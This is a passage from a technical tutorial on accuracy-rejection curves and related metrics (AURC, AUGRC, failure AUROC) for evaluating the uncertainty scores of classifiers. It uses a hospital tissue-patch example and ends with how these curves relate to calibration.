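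Usually no real score can reach this curve. In the earlier batch of 100 patches like A and 100 like B, the classifier gets about 75% right. If a hospital rejects 50 patches, the perfect curve is at 100%. The hospital's best real option is to reject 50 of the A patches, which gives about 82%, because nothing in the input separates the A patches that are wrong from those that are right. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the perfect curve and the real one the selective classification gap. They list this kind of label noise as one of its sources, so a large gap doesn't prove that the score is bad.

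The random curve is flat because a random sample of the predictions has, on average, the same accuracy as the whole set. A single random order can stray far from that average. If the ten predictions above are shuffled, the three that remain after seven rejections are all correct in 35 of 120 cases, or 29% of the time. After three rejections, a shuffled order does at least as well as the example 18% of the time. So although the example curve stays above the random one throughout, it is only weak evidence that its score separates errors from correct predictions better than chance.

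Some plots also count the rejected cases. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, explain that if an expert answers every rejected case correctly, the error rate under random rejection falls in a straight line instead of staying level. In the example, rejecting three of the ten predictions by uncertainty gives the classifier and expert a combined accuracy of 90%, compared with an average of 79% if the three are chosen at random. Combined accuracy rises even with an uninformative uncertainty score, so readers need to know whether the vertical axis includes rejected cases.

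### Ties and threshold grids

Tied scores leave the order of some predictions undetermined. Suppose the last four of the ten predictions all have the same score. The classifier is wrong on two of these. If the sorting routine happens to drop the two errors first, accuracy with eight kept is 87.5%. If it drops the two right ones first, it is 62.5%. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) warns that sorting ties by correctness makes a score look better than it is, and replaces the arbitrary order with the average over all orders. Suppose the user has already kept b predictions containing E errors, and the tied block has m predictions containing e errors. The expected error rate after keeping j of the block is

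(E + j × e/m) / (b + j)

With b = 6, E = 1, m = 4, e = 2 and j = 2, the error rate is 2/8, so the accuracy is 75%. Gogulapati uses the same rule.

Ties among the most certain predictions distort the right-hand side of the curve. In single-precision arithmetic, Φ(z) rounds to exactly 1 when z is above about 5.4, so a confident Gaussian process classifier can give thousands of patches a probability of 1. Sorting by |m|/√(1 + s²) gives the same order without the rounding. Scores based on votes have a similar problem. In *Confidence in classification*, Krzanowski, Fieldsend and colleagues drew many classifiers from a Bayesian posterior and scored each prediction by the share that agreed on the label. All of them agreed on some predictions, so no threshold could reject these, and the curves generally stopped about half-way across the plot.

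Many programs compute accuracy at each threshold in a grid instead of dropping predictions one at a time. Nadeem and colleagues divided the range of class probabilities into 500 steps. Evenly spaced probability thresholds can produce very unevenly spaced rejection rates. If 90% of a classifier's predictions have a confidence above 0.99, a grid from 0.50 to 0.99 covers only rejection rates up to 10%, and plotting software fills the rest with a straight line. Quantiles of the score are a better grid because each step rejects about the same number of predictions.

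Rounding also matters when the test set is small. At 75% coverage, Gogulapati's rule rounds up the number of predictions to keep, and the rule in *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* rounds it down. On the ten predictions above, rounding up keeps eight and gives 75% accuracy, while rounding down keeps seven and gives 85.7%.

### Rejecting a fixed share or rejecting above a threshold

Each point on the curve can be used as a policy in two ways. A hospital can collect a day's patches and send the most uncertain 10% to a pathologist. Or it can note the uncertainty score at which the curve reaches 10% rejection and send every patch that scores above it. The two policies give the same results on the test set but can differ on new patches.

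Rejecting a fixed share keeps the pathologists' workload constant, but the hospital has to wait for a whole batch, and whether it rejects a patch depends on the others in that batch. A fixed threshold allows a decision as soon as a patch arrives, but the workload varies. If the hospital gets 1,000 patches a day and each has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, it will usually reject between about 80 and 120. If a new stain makes the classifier less certain, the number could rise to 250. Under the fixed-share policy the pathologists would still see 100 patches, and the classifier would label 150 that the threshold would have rejected. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* evaluates the two policies separately and, for the threshold, reports the rejection rate it actually achieved.

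### Reading the shape

The left-hand end of the curve is usually the most informative part, because it uses nearly all the data. If a user has rejected a share r and then rejects a little more, accuracy on the rest changes at the rate

(A − a) / (1 − r)

where A is the accuracy of the predictions kept so far and a is the accuracy of the ones being dropped. At the left end r is 0, so the slope is simply the difference between the two accuracies. Suppose a two-class classifier is 90% accurate and its most uncertain predictions are no better than coin tosses. Accuracy then rises by about 0.4 percentage points for each 1% of predictions rejected. This is the steepest start possible if the class probabilities are correct, because the predicted label then has at least a 50% chance of being right. A steeper start means that the classifier is wrong more than half the time on its most uncertain predictions,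 so it would do better to switch those labels. On a small test set it may only be chance.

Confident errors cause dips in the curve. In the example, the 4th prediction is wrong but stays in the kept set until the user has dropped six others. Its weight grows from one in ten to one in four, which pulls accuracy down from 85.7% to 75%. In general, an error at position k limits accuracy to 1 − 1/k when k predictions remain. If the most certain prediction is wrong, the curve ends at 0%, however large the test set. A long decline on the right of the curve for a large test set is more serious than a dip from one error, because the classifier is sure and wrong on a whole group of inputs.

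A flat curve means the dropped predictions are as accurate as the kept ones, so rejecting by the score works no better than rejecting at random. It can also mean that the classifier makes almost no errors, which leaves little room for improvement.

A falling curve means that the more certain predictions are wrong more often. The first thing to check is the sign of the score, since sorting a confidence as if it were an uncertainty rejects the most certain predictions first. But a correctly computed score can also produce a falling curve, as the latent variance did for patches A and B.

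In *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*, Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier (2026) measured the correlation between uncertainty and error on 99 data sets. For simple classifiers such as single decision trees, the correlation was negative on 29% of the data sets. A method that compares each input with the training examples cut this to 5%. The data sets had fewer than 600 examples each, so a few confident errors could have made some of the correlations negative by chance. Even so, we can't assume that uncertainty scores will tend to be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones.

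An accuracy-rejection curve can rise overall but fall for one group of inputs. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) explains this using the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, made positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Accuracy at a threshold τ is the share of margins above τ, divided by that share plus the share below −τ. If the margins in one group follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, accuracy rises from 84% without rejection to 96% at τ = 1. In a group with mean −0.25 and the same standard deviation, it falls from 40% to 32%. In the study's experiments, average accuracy typically rose with rejection, while accuracy in the worst group, which had many confident errors, could rise or fall. A hospital with several scanners should therefore draw a separate curve for each.

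Accuracy can also hide a failure on a rare class. If 5% of patches show tumour and the classifier rejects nearly all of those first, accuracy on the rest approaches 100%, but the classifier finds almost no tumours. *Estimation of Confidence Bounds in Binary Classification* (2026), which compares a Gaussian process classifier with a kernel method, plots precision and recall against coverage instead of accuracy. Here, precision is the share of "tumour" labels that are right, and recall is the share of tumours that get that label.

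### Why the right-hand end is noisy

As the rejection rate rises, each point on the curve is computed from fewer predictions. Suppose ten predictions remain and all are correct. If the true error rate for such predictions is e, the chance of seeing no errors in ten is (1 − e)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when e is 0.26. So at 95% confidence, ten correct predictions out of ten are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%.

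This is the simplest case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact limit for proportions that Gogulapati uses to certify thresholds. With k errors among n kept predictions, the limit is the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. One error among ten kept predictions gives a limit of 39%. With no errors, the limit is about 3% for 100 kept predictions and 0.3% for 1,000. The three predictions that give 100% accuracy in the ten-patch example are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%.

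The noise depends on the number of predictions kept, so with a larger test set it only appears at a higher rejection rate. With 30,000 test patches, rejecting 99% leaves 300. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) derives a looser limit on the noise. The chance that the observed error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of predictions kept. At 95% confidence, the margin is 43 percentage points for ten predictions and 4.3 for 1,000, so a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many predictions. The paper concludes that evaluations should concentrate on moderate coverage.

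When Krzanowski and colleagues compared three versions of a classifier, the curves crossed so often on test sets of 70 and 89 cases that the researchers drew no conclusion. The expected pattern appeared more clearly on the larger test sets.

One remedy is to end the plot when too few predictions remain, for example when only 100 are left. Another is to mark the uncertainty on the plot. *Estimation of Confidence Bounds in Binary Classification* adds a vertical line at the coverage where the lower confidence bound on the success rate is 95%. These bounds apply to a point chosen in advance. If a user picks the highest point on the curve and then computes the bound there, it will be too optimistic.

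### Bootstrap bands and repeated splits

A bootstrap band shows the noise along the whole curve. The user draws N predictions from the test set with replacement, keeping each prediction's score and whether it was correct, and builds a new curve from them. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the accuracies at each rejection rate form the band. To compare two scores, the user should apply both to the same draws so that both are subject to the same sampling variation.

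The band fails when few predictions are kept, which is where it is most needed. If the 50 most certain predictions are all correct, almost every draw has 100% accuracy when ten are kept, and the band shrinks to a line. The Clopper-Pearson limit is better in such cases.

The band is also too narrow if the predictions are not independent. Patches from one slide share a patient, stain and scanner, so a slide with an unusual stain can produce hundreds of errors at once. The user should therefore draw whole slides with replacement rather than single patches.

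Shuffling the scores many times while keeping the errors fixed gives a second kind of band, for the random curve. If the real curve lies inside this band, either the test set is too small to show that the score works or the score doesn't work.

None of this accounts for luck in training, because the classifier stays the same throughout. Measuring that requires training again on different splits of the data, as Nadeem and colleagues did for gene-expression data, where samples are scarce. They divided each data set into ten parts, tested on each part after training on the other nine, and repeated this ten times with new divisions, which gave 100 curves to average. Their colon cancer data covered only 62 people, so each test part had about six, and a single curve moved in steps of about a sixth. The average is much smoother, but it still rests on 62 people, so it looks more certain than it is.

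Instead of averaging, one can pool the test predictions from all the parts and draw one curve, which can give quite different results. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does both for a classifier trained on five splits, and explains that pooling mixes confidence values that each split's model rescaled by a different amount.

The problem is worse for the latent variance of a Gaussian process because its scale depends on the amplitude. If the optimiser finds an amplitude of 4 in one split and 1 in another, patches from the first split can have latent variances up to four times as large. The user would then reject mostly patches from that split, whether or not they were harder to classify. Averaging the splits' separate curves at each rejection rate avoids this.

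### Where the curve comes from

Chow's 1970 paper treated the error rate as a function of the rejection rate. Krzanowski and colleagues credit Battiti and Colla (1994) with showing that classifiers should be compared over a range of rejection rates, and with plotting accuracy against rejection to do it. In their own study, which is undated but cites work up to 2004, they applied the idea to Bayesian classifiers that label an input by the votes of similar training examples. They sorted test cases into "sure correct", "sure incorrect" and "unsure", and plotted the sure incorrect share against the unsure share.

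In that plot, unlike the modern one, both shares are fractions of the whole test set. The sure incorrect share can therefore never rise as the user rejects more cases, so a falling line doesn't by itself show that the rejections are well chosen. The line should be compared with random rejection, which on average gives a straight line down to zero. On the Pima data, one of their sets, the classifier was wrong on 22.9% of cases. Rejecting 6.8% of all cases brought the sure incorrect share down to 18.75%, while random rejection would have brought it to about 21.3%.

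Two papers from 2009 use the curve under its present name. Hühn and Hüllermeier (2009), in *FR3*, built classifiers from fuzzy if-then rules. They scored conflict between the rules and the lack of any applicable rule separately, and these scores roughly match aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their horizontal axis was the threshold rather than the rejection rate, so the curves were flat over any range of thresholds that contained no prediction's score. Rejecting by conflict improved accuracy on all 30 data sets, and rejecting by lack of an applicable rule improved it on 29.

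Nadeem and colleagues formally defined the curve and proposed using it to choose between classifiers. They argued that the most accurate classifier without rejection may not be the most accurate with it. In one of their simulations, a support vector machine beat a random forest by 87% to 85% when both labeled every case, but the forest was more accurate when each rejected half the cases.

The curve is now a standard check on uncertainty scores, though not everyone who rejects predictions draws one. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reviews 53 papers, most of them on recordings such as heart and brain signals. Of these, 34% used uncertainty to reject difficult samples, the most common use. The papers date from before 2024, so current practice may differ. Of six papers cited for checking how accuracy and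 coverage change under rejection, three tried only one threshold. The reviewers recommend testing a range of thresholds, because the right balance between accuracy and coverage is rarely known in advance and a single threshold doesn't allow a fair comparison.

The same method works for systems that produce no class probabilities. *CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) put questions about images to groups of three AI models, sampled several answers from each and grouped the answers by meaning. The spread of the answers served as the uncertainty score, and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve measured how well the score identified questions to decline.

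## Reducing the curve to one number and comparing models

A benchmark with 13 uncertainty scores and 6 data sets produces 78 accuracy-rejection curves, too many to compare by eye, so most studies reduce each curve to one number, usually the area under some version of it. These numbers work well for comparing two uncertainty scores on the same predictions. They can be misleading when the classifiers differ, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors before any predictions are rejected and can have a better area even if its uncertainty score is useless.

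### Five summaries of ten predictions

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over every possible number of kept predictions. In the ten-patch example, the classifier is wrong on the 4th, 8th and 10th most certain patches. The error rates with one to ten patches kept are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 3/10, and their average is 0.153. A lower AURC is better. Rejecting patches in random order gives an AURC of 0.3 on average, which is the error rate with nothing rejected. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 1 minus AURC, so it contains the same information.

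Even a perfect ordering has an AURC above zero, because a user who keeps more than 70% of the patches has to keep some errors. In the example its AURC is 0.065. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* subtracts this amount and calls the rest the excess AURC, which here is 0.088. For a large test set with error rate r, the AURC of the perfect ordering is close to

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

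With only ten predictions, the formula is inaccurate (it gives 0.050). But for the paper's network, which is wrong on 29% of 10,000 images, the exact and approximate values are both 0.0480.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, divide the excess by the excess of a random ordering. This normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. In the example it is 0.088/(0.3 − 0.065), or 0.38. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, uses the same scale under the name relative AURC.

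Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The example has 3 wrong and 7 right predictions, which make 21 pairs. The wrong predictions are the 4th, 8th and 10th, and they are less certain than 3, 6 and 7 of the right ones, respectively. So 16 pairs are in the correct order, and failure AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. A random order gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect order gives 1.

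*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). The generalised risk is the share of all predictions, including the rejected ones, that are both wrong and kept. With one to ten patches kept, it is 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The area under the line through these points, starting from 0 at zero coverage, is 0.095.

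AUGRC depends only on the accuracy and the failure AUROC. To see why, draw two predictions at random and use the second one's uncertainty as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the first is wrong and still passes. This can happen when the second is right but less certain than the first, which has probability (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc). It can also happen when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)², and in half of those cases the first is the more certain. So

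AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

For the ten predictions, this gives (5/21) × 0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095, which matches the area.

Programs integrate the curve differently. Joining the AURC points with straight lines gives 0.138 instead of 0.153, because the line starts at a coverage of 0.1. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* also divides by the width of the range covered, which would give 0.154. These differences almost vanish with thousands of predictions, but on a small test set they can exceed the difference between two methods.

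### Why a better area need not mean better uncertainty

Suppose a second classifier is 95% accurate but orders its predictions at random. On a large test set it compares with the ten-patch classifier as follows:

| Summary | Ten-patch example, 70% accurate | Random score, 95% accurate | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.050 | lower |
| Excess AURC | 0.088 | 0.049 | lower |
| AUGRC | 0.095 | 0.025 | lower |
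| Normalised AURC | 0.38 | 1 | lower |
| Failure AUROC | 0.76 | 0.50 | higher |

AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC are all better for the classifier with the useless score. For AURC and AUGRC this is intentional, since both combine accuracy with ranking. A hospital choosing between these two should take the more accurate one, but the smaller area does not show that its uncertainty score is better.

The excess AURC is more misleading, because it still depends on accuracy even after subtracting the AURC of a perfect ordering. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* recommends it for comparisons across problems. But at error rate r, a random order has an excess of −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.250 when r is 30% and 0.049 when r is 5%. An accurate classifier can therefore have a small excess even if its uncertainty score is poor. The normalised version fixes this by dividing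 by the excess of a random order.

Cattelan and Silva tested 84 image classifiers that other groups had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, had an error rate that never fell below 5% however many predictions the user rejected. A vision transformer, ViT-L/16-384, reached a 2% error rate while keeping 61.9% of its predictions. EfficientNet-V2-XL's problem was its confidence score. When Cattelan and Silva centred and rescaled its raw outputs for each image and used the largest as the score, it reached a 2% error rate while keeping 55.3% of its predictions, without changing any predicted labels.

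After similar tuning of all 84 networks, accuracy almost entirely determined how well each one did with rejection. A difference in area therefore mostly reflects accuracy once the networks are tuned, but before tuning it may come from a badly chosen score that a few lines of code would fix.

Even failure AUROC does not measure the score alone when the classifiers differ, because they make different errors. Suppose 2% of the test labels are wrong, no score can detect these cases, and both classifiers rank all their other errors perfectly. If a classifier is 70% accurate, the wrong labels make up a fifteenth of its errors and its failure AUROC is 0.97. At 95% accuracy they make up two fifths of the errors, and failure AUROC falls to 0.80. The more accurate classifier has the lower failure AUROC only because it makes fewer of the errors that are easy to detect.

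### How much a confident error counts

An error at position k counts in the error rate at every coverage from k predictions upwards. It therefore adds

(1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N) / N

to AURC. With 10,000 predictions, an error on the most certain one adds 0.00098, about 14 times as much as an error half-way down the list. In AUGRC the ratio is only 2. Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives confident errors too much weight, and that it breaks a basic requirement for such a measure: if accuracy stays the same and the ranking improves, the number should improve as well.

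If the most certain of the ten predictions were wrong instead of the 4th, AURC would rise from 0.153 to 0.337, worse than the 0.3 of a random order. However, 13 of the 21 pairs would still be in the correct order, giving a failure AUROC of 0.62, and AUGRC would be 0.125, better than the 0.15 of a random order.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 uncertainty scores for neural networks on 6 image data sets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC, to see how often the choice of measure matters. The top three scores changed on 5 of the 6. To check whether chance had caused the changes, they repeated the ranking on 500 bootstrap samples of each test set and averaged the ranks. The order was stable under each measure, so most of the difference comes from the choice of measure. However, on the unshifted test set of CAMELYON17-WILDS, which contains tissue images, all 13 scores ranked the same under both measures.

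Their clearest case comes from CIFAR-10. DeepGamblers trains a network to produce a "reservation" score, while Monte Carlo dropout runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and takes the entropy of the average prediction. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking, but Monte Carlo dropout had the better AURC because four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors were confident ones, all among its most certain 27% of predictions.

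A few confident errors can have a large effect on AURC. With 446 errors in 10,000 predictions, a perfect ordering, which ranks all the errors as the least certain predictions, has an AURC of about 0.0010. One error on the most certain prediction would add about as much as all 446 errors do in that ordering. Traub and colleagues examined the confident errors and found that the photographs were ambiguous or had the wrong label. A ranking of models by AURC can therefore depend on a few labelling mistakes in the test set.

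### The case for keeping AURC

AURC still has a reasonable defence. Consider two scores for a classifier that is wrong on 3 of 10 patches. Score C places the errors 3rd, 9th and 10th, and score D places them 6th, 7th and 8th. The first five columns of numbers give the error rate among the patches kept:

| Score | Keep 10 | Keep 8 | Keep 7 | Keep 5 | Keep 3 | AURC | AUGRC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
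| C | 30% | 12.5% | 14% | 20% | 33% | 0.174 | 0.095 | 0.76 |
| D | 30% | 37.5% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0.146 | 0.105 | 0.71 |

D has the better AURC, and C has the better AUGRC and failure AUROC. Under Traub and colleagues' requirement, this is a fault in AURC, because the two models have the same accuracy and C puts more pairs in the correct order. But a hospital that rejects half its patches should choose D, which makes no errors on the other half, while one that rejects a fifth should choose C.

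AURC and AUGRC differ in how they weight rejection rates. At any fixed coverage c, the generalised risk is c times the selective risk, so both risks rank two scores in the same order. When averaging the selective risk, AURC weights every coverage equally, while AUGRC weights each coverage in proportion to c. As a result, three quarters of the weight in AUGRC falls on rejection rates below 50%, compared with half in AURC. Most hospitals would reject far fewer than half of their cases, which favours AUGRC. But AURC is more relevant to someone who automates only the easiest tenth of a task and so rejects 90% of cases.

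Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as an estimate of the error rate a user will see among the kept predictions if the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random. AUGRC instead measures the share of all cases that end in an undetected error. A patient whose result the classifier has accepted cares about the error rate among kept predictions. AURC's heavy penalty for confident errors may also be what a user wants, since no pathologist will check those cases.

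A second worry is that a measure with such uneven weights might be hard to estimate from a limited test set. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, studied this directly. They proved that AURC on an unlimited test set is an ordinary average of the losses in which each prediction has the weight

−ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of predictions with equal or lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 at the median, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 6.9 at the 99.9th. It averages exactly 1, so a score unrelated to the errors has an AURC equal to the error rate.

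The usual estimate of AURC is slightly biased on a finite test set, but Zhou and colleagues proved that it converges to the true value, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n) for n test predictions. At that rate, a hundred times as many predictions make the error about eight times smaller, compared with ten times for a simple average. When Zhou and colleagues computed the estimate on batches of 8 to 1,024 test predictions, it approached the value for the full test set as the batches grew. A simpler substitute from Franc and colleagues was too low, and twice that substitute was usually too high.

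These results address the worry about estimating AURC, but not the criticism by Traub and colleagues, which concerns what AURC measures. A mislabelled image at the top of the list raises AURC even with an unlimited test set.

Zhou and colleagues also used AURC as a training loss. Fine-tuning an 18-layer network with it gave an AURC about 10% lower than fine-tuning with the usual loss on CIFAR-10, and about 2% lower on CIFAR-100. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) points out that the weights in this loss resemble those of the inverse focal loss, which emphasises predictions the network already makes with confidence.

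When two scores belong to the same classifier, AUGRC gives no evidence beyond failure AUROC about which score is better. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes that accuracy is then the same for both scores, so AUGRC is a linear function of failure AUROC and the two metrics must rank the scores identically.

None of the five summaries accounts for how serious an error is unless the user supplies that information. Suppose one of the three errors in the ten-patch example is a missed tumour with a loss of 10, and the other two are false alarms with a loss of 1. AURC is 0.153 whichever error is the missed tumour. If we average the losses instead of the errors, the area is 1.14 when the missed tumour is the 4th most certain prediction and 0.24 when it is the 10th. *UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models, proves more generally that two systems can have the same selective risk at every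 coverage and still differ in usefulness, and that AURC can even be better for the less useful one. Both AURC and AUGRC accept losses in place of errors, so users who can assign losses can easily fix this.

### What the gap to the perfect curve contains

The excess AURC compares a score with an ordering that usually no score can achieve. Rabanser and Papernot tried to explain the shortfall. Their selective classification gap, added up over all coverages, is the excess AURC. They bound the gap at each coverage by a sum of five terms:

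- label noise, the errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the kept inputs;
- approximation error, which arises when the model is too simple to learn the best labels;
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by keeping the wrong inputs;
- statistical noise from a finite test set, which shrinks with the square root of its size;
- a remainder for imperfect training and for test data that differ from the training data.

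The ranking term compares choosing predictions by the score in use with choosing the same number by the true chance that each is right. In the earlier batch of patches like A and B, with 50 of the 200 rejected, the best real score gives an accuracy of 82%. This is 18 points below the perfect curve, and all of that gap comes from label noise. Rejecting by latent variance gives 68%, which widens the gap to 32 points, of which 14 are ranking error that a better score would remove.

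The true chance of error is unknown in real data, so this split is hard to make. The bound is also loose, because adding the ranking term can count the same errors twice. Label noise and badly chosen labels already account for every error among the kept predictions, and the gap can't exceed that error rate. Rabanser and Papernot warn that the terms interact, since a more flexible model often improves both the labels and the ranking.

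Their experiments change one source at a time. On artificial data with two interlocking crescent-shaped classes, more noise lowered the curve, and a simple linear model left a larger gap than a small neural network. The same patterns appeared on photographs, where the noisy cases were images that human labellers had disagreed about. The gap widened when the test data shifted away from the training data, as with corrupted CIFAR-10 images and the new-hospital images of CAMELYON17-WILDS.

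In the most useful experiment, Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100 and compared four ways of scoring confidence, averaging over five training runs. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant so that its stated probabilities better match observed frequencies, greatly improved calibration but left the excess AURC almost unchanged. Relabeling doubtful examples during training improved it slightly, and averaging five separately trained networks improved it most.

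The accuracy-rejection curve depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. Temperature scaling can't change that order with two classes, but it can with three or more, so its effect on the curve isn't always exactly zero.

Because the excess AURC depends on accuracy, some of these findings are stronger than others. The temperature scaling result is the most secure, because the method doesn't change any predicted label, so accuracy stays the same. The averaged networks make different predictions from a single network, so part of their improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than better ranking. A simple model would tend to have a larger excess AURC than a flexible one even if both ranked their errors equally well.

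### Rules for a fair comparison

The cleanest way to compare uncertainty scores is to use one trained classifier and one test set. The errors are then the same for every score, so any difference in area comes from how the scores rank the predictions. This is easy with a variational Gaussian process classifier, because the latent variance and the class probability are two scores for the same predicted labels. AURC and its excess and normalised versions will all put the scores in the same order, so reporting one of them is enough. Failure AUROC can be reported beside it to show whether a few confident errors decided the result.

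Two different classifiers can sometimes be compared on the same predictions too. The user takes the labels from one classifier and uses each model to compute the probability that those labels are wrong. This tests both models' uncertainty on identical errors, but it may favour the model that didn't produce the labels, because that model is less likely to make the same mistakes.

Where the predictions must differ, the report should give each classifier's accuracy next to its area. The Pap smear study, which classified 917 images of cervical cells, is a good example. It compared an average of two networks with the better of the two and found no significant difference in accuracy. The average had a lower AURC, 0.0022 against 0.0045, and the lower value in all five test folds. Since accuracy was so similar, better ranking probably explains the difference. But the average missed 14 abnormal cells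 where the single network missed 10, and its probabilities were less well calibrated, so a laboratory might still prefer the single network.

The same study reports that the share of predictions a user could keep without error rose from 18.3% to 72.8%. That figure is more dramatic but much less reliable, because it depends entirely on the confidence ranking of a single image, the most confident mistake.

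Each area also needs an interval. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a 95% interval from 200 bootstrap resamples. A comparison of two models needs an interval for the difference between their scores.

Finally, the area should be reported with the error rates at a few realistic coverages. Gogulapati gives them at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* describes a method that was best when the user kept 50–70% of cases and worse at 80%, yet had the better area. In one experiment in *One Score, Two Decisions*, one score did better over the whole curve, but the other had an error rate 8.2 percentage points lower at the chosen operating point, though neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. A hospital that already knows how many patches its pathologists can read should compare the scores at the corresponding rejection rate and use the area only as a secondary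 check.

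## Testing calibration, which the curve cannot do

An accuracy-rejection curve depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so it can look the same whether or not a classifier is calibrated. To test calibration, a user has to compare the predicted probabilities with how often the predictions were right.

### Why the curve ignores the size of the scores

Let u be an uncertainty score and g any strictly increasing function. Replacing every score u by g(u) preserves the order of the predictions, including ties. For every k, the k most certain predictions are therefore the same, with the same errors among them, so accuracy at each rejection rate does not change. AURC, AUGRC and failure AUROC do not change either, because they depend only on the order and the errors.

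The ten-patch example gave the order of the patches but no probabilities. Suppose the classifier gave the confidences in the third column below. The last column replaces each confidence c by 1 − 0.2(1 − c), which cuts every stated chance of error to a fifth of its value.

| Position | Label | Confidence c | 1 − 0.2(1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.92 | 0.984 |
| 2 | right | 0.88 | 0.976 |
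| 3 | right | 0.84 | 0.968 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.78 | 0.956 |
| 5 | right | 0.72 | 0.944 |
| 6 | right | 0.66 | 0.932 |
| 7 | right | 0.60 | 0.920 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.56 | 0.912 |
| 9 | right | 0.53 | 0.906 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.51 | 0.902 |
| Mean | 70% right | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The first set of confidences has a mean of 0.70, which equals the accuracy. The second has a mean of 0.94, so the classifier is far too confident on average. Yet both have the same accuracy-rejection curve, which starts at 70%, reaches 85.7% after three rejections and ends at 100%. Other increasing functions would put the average confidence anywhere between 50% and 100% without changing the curve.

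### Calibrated probabilities that are useless for rejection

A calibrated classifier can also have a flat accuracy-rejection curve. Suppose 30% of patches show tumour and a classifier gives every patch a probability of 0.3. It labels all of them "no tumour" with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, so it is calibrated. But every patch has the same score, so the user can only reject at random, and the curve is flat. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) makes the same point with a classifier that always gives 0.5 when the two classes are equally common. Both classifiers lack sharpness, also called refinement, which means probabilities close enough to 0 and 1 to be informative.

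If a classifier is calibrated, its accuracy on the kept predictions equals their average confidence, apart from chance. Rejecting the least confident predictions never lowers that average, so the curve never falls. A clear fall on a large test set therefore shows that the confidences are miscalibrated. However, the table above shows that the curve can also rise when they are miscalibrated.

The user can easily add the average confidence of the kept predictions to the plot of their accuracy. With five of the ten predictions kept, accuracy is 80% for both sets, but average confidence is 83% for the first and 97% for the second. If the accuracy and confidence lines agree at every rejection rate on a large test set, the classifier is calibrated, because their values at any two rates determine the gap between confidence and accuracy for the predictions in between.

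### Changing the latent variance

Multiplying or dividing every latent variance of a Gaussian process classifier by ten does not change the accuracy-rejection curve if the user rejects by latent variance. If the user rejects by class probability, the same scaling can reorder the predictions, as in the earlier example where the variances were ten times too large.

Variances that are too small can do the same. Suppose patch A has m = 1 and s² = 0.1, and patch B has m = 1.5 and s² = 3. Their probabilities of tumour are Φ(1/√1.1) = 0.83 and Φ(1.5/√4) = 0.77, so the user rejects B first. Dividing both variances by ten changes the probabilities to 0.84 and 0.91, so the user rejects A first. With these two variances, the order reverses whenever B's mean is between 1.13 and 1.91 times A's.

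The reversal happens because the new probability depends on m and s² separately, not just on the old probability. If every patch had the same latent variance, the order would not change. Even when the curve moves, it shows only which set of variances ranks the errors better, and both sets may still give the wrong probabilities.

### Reliability diagrams

The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram. The user sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In a bin of 100 predictions with 80% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is 4 percentage points, so small departures from the diagonal mean little unless the bins are large.

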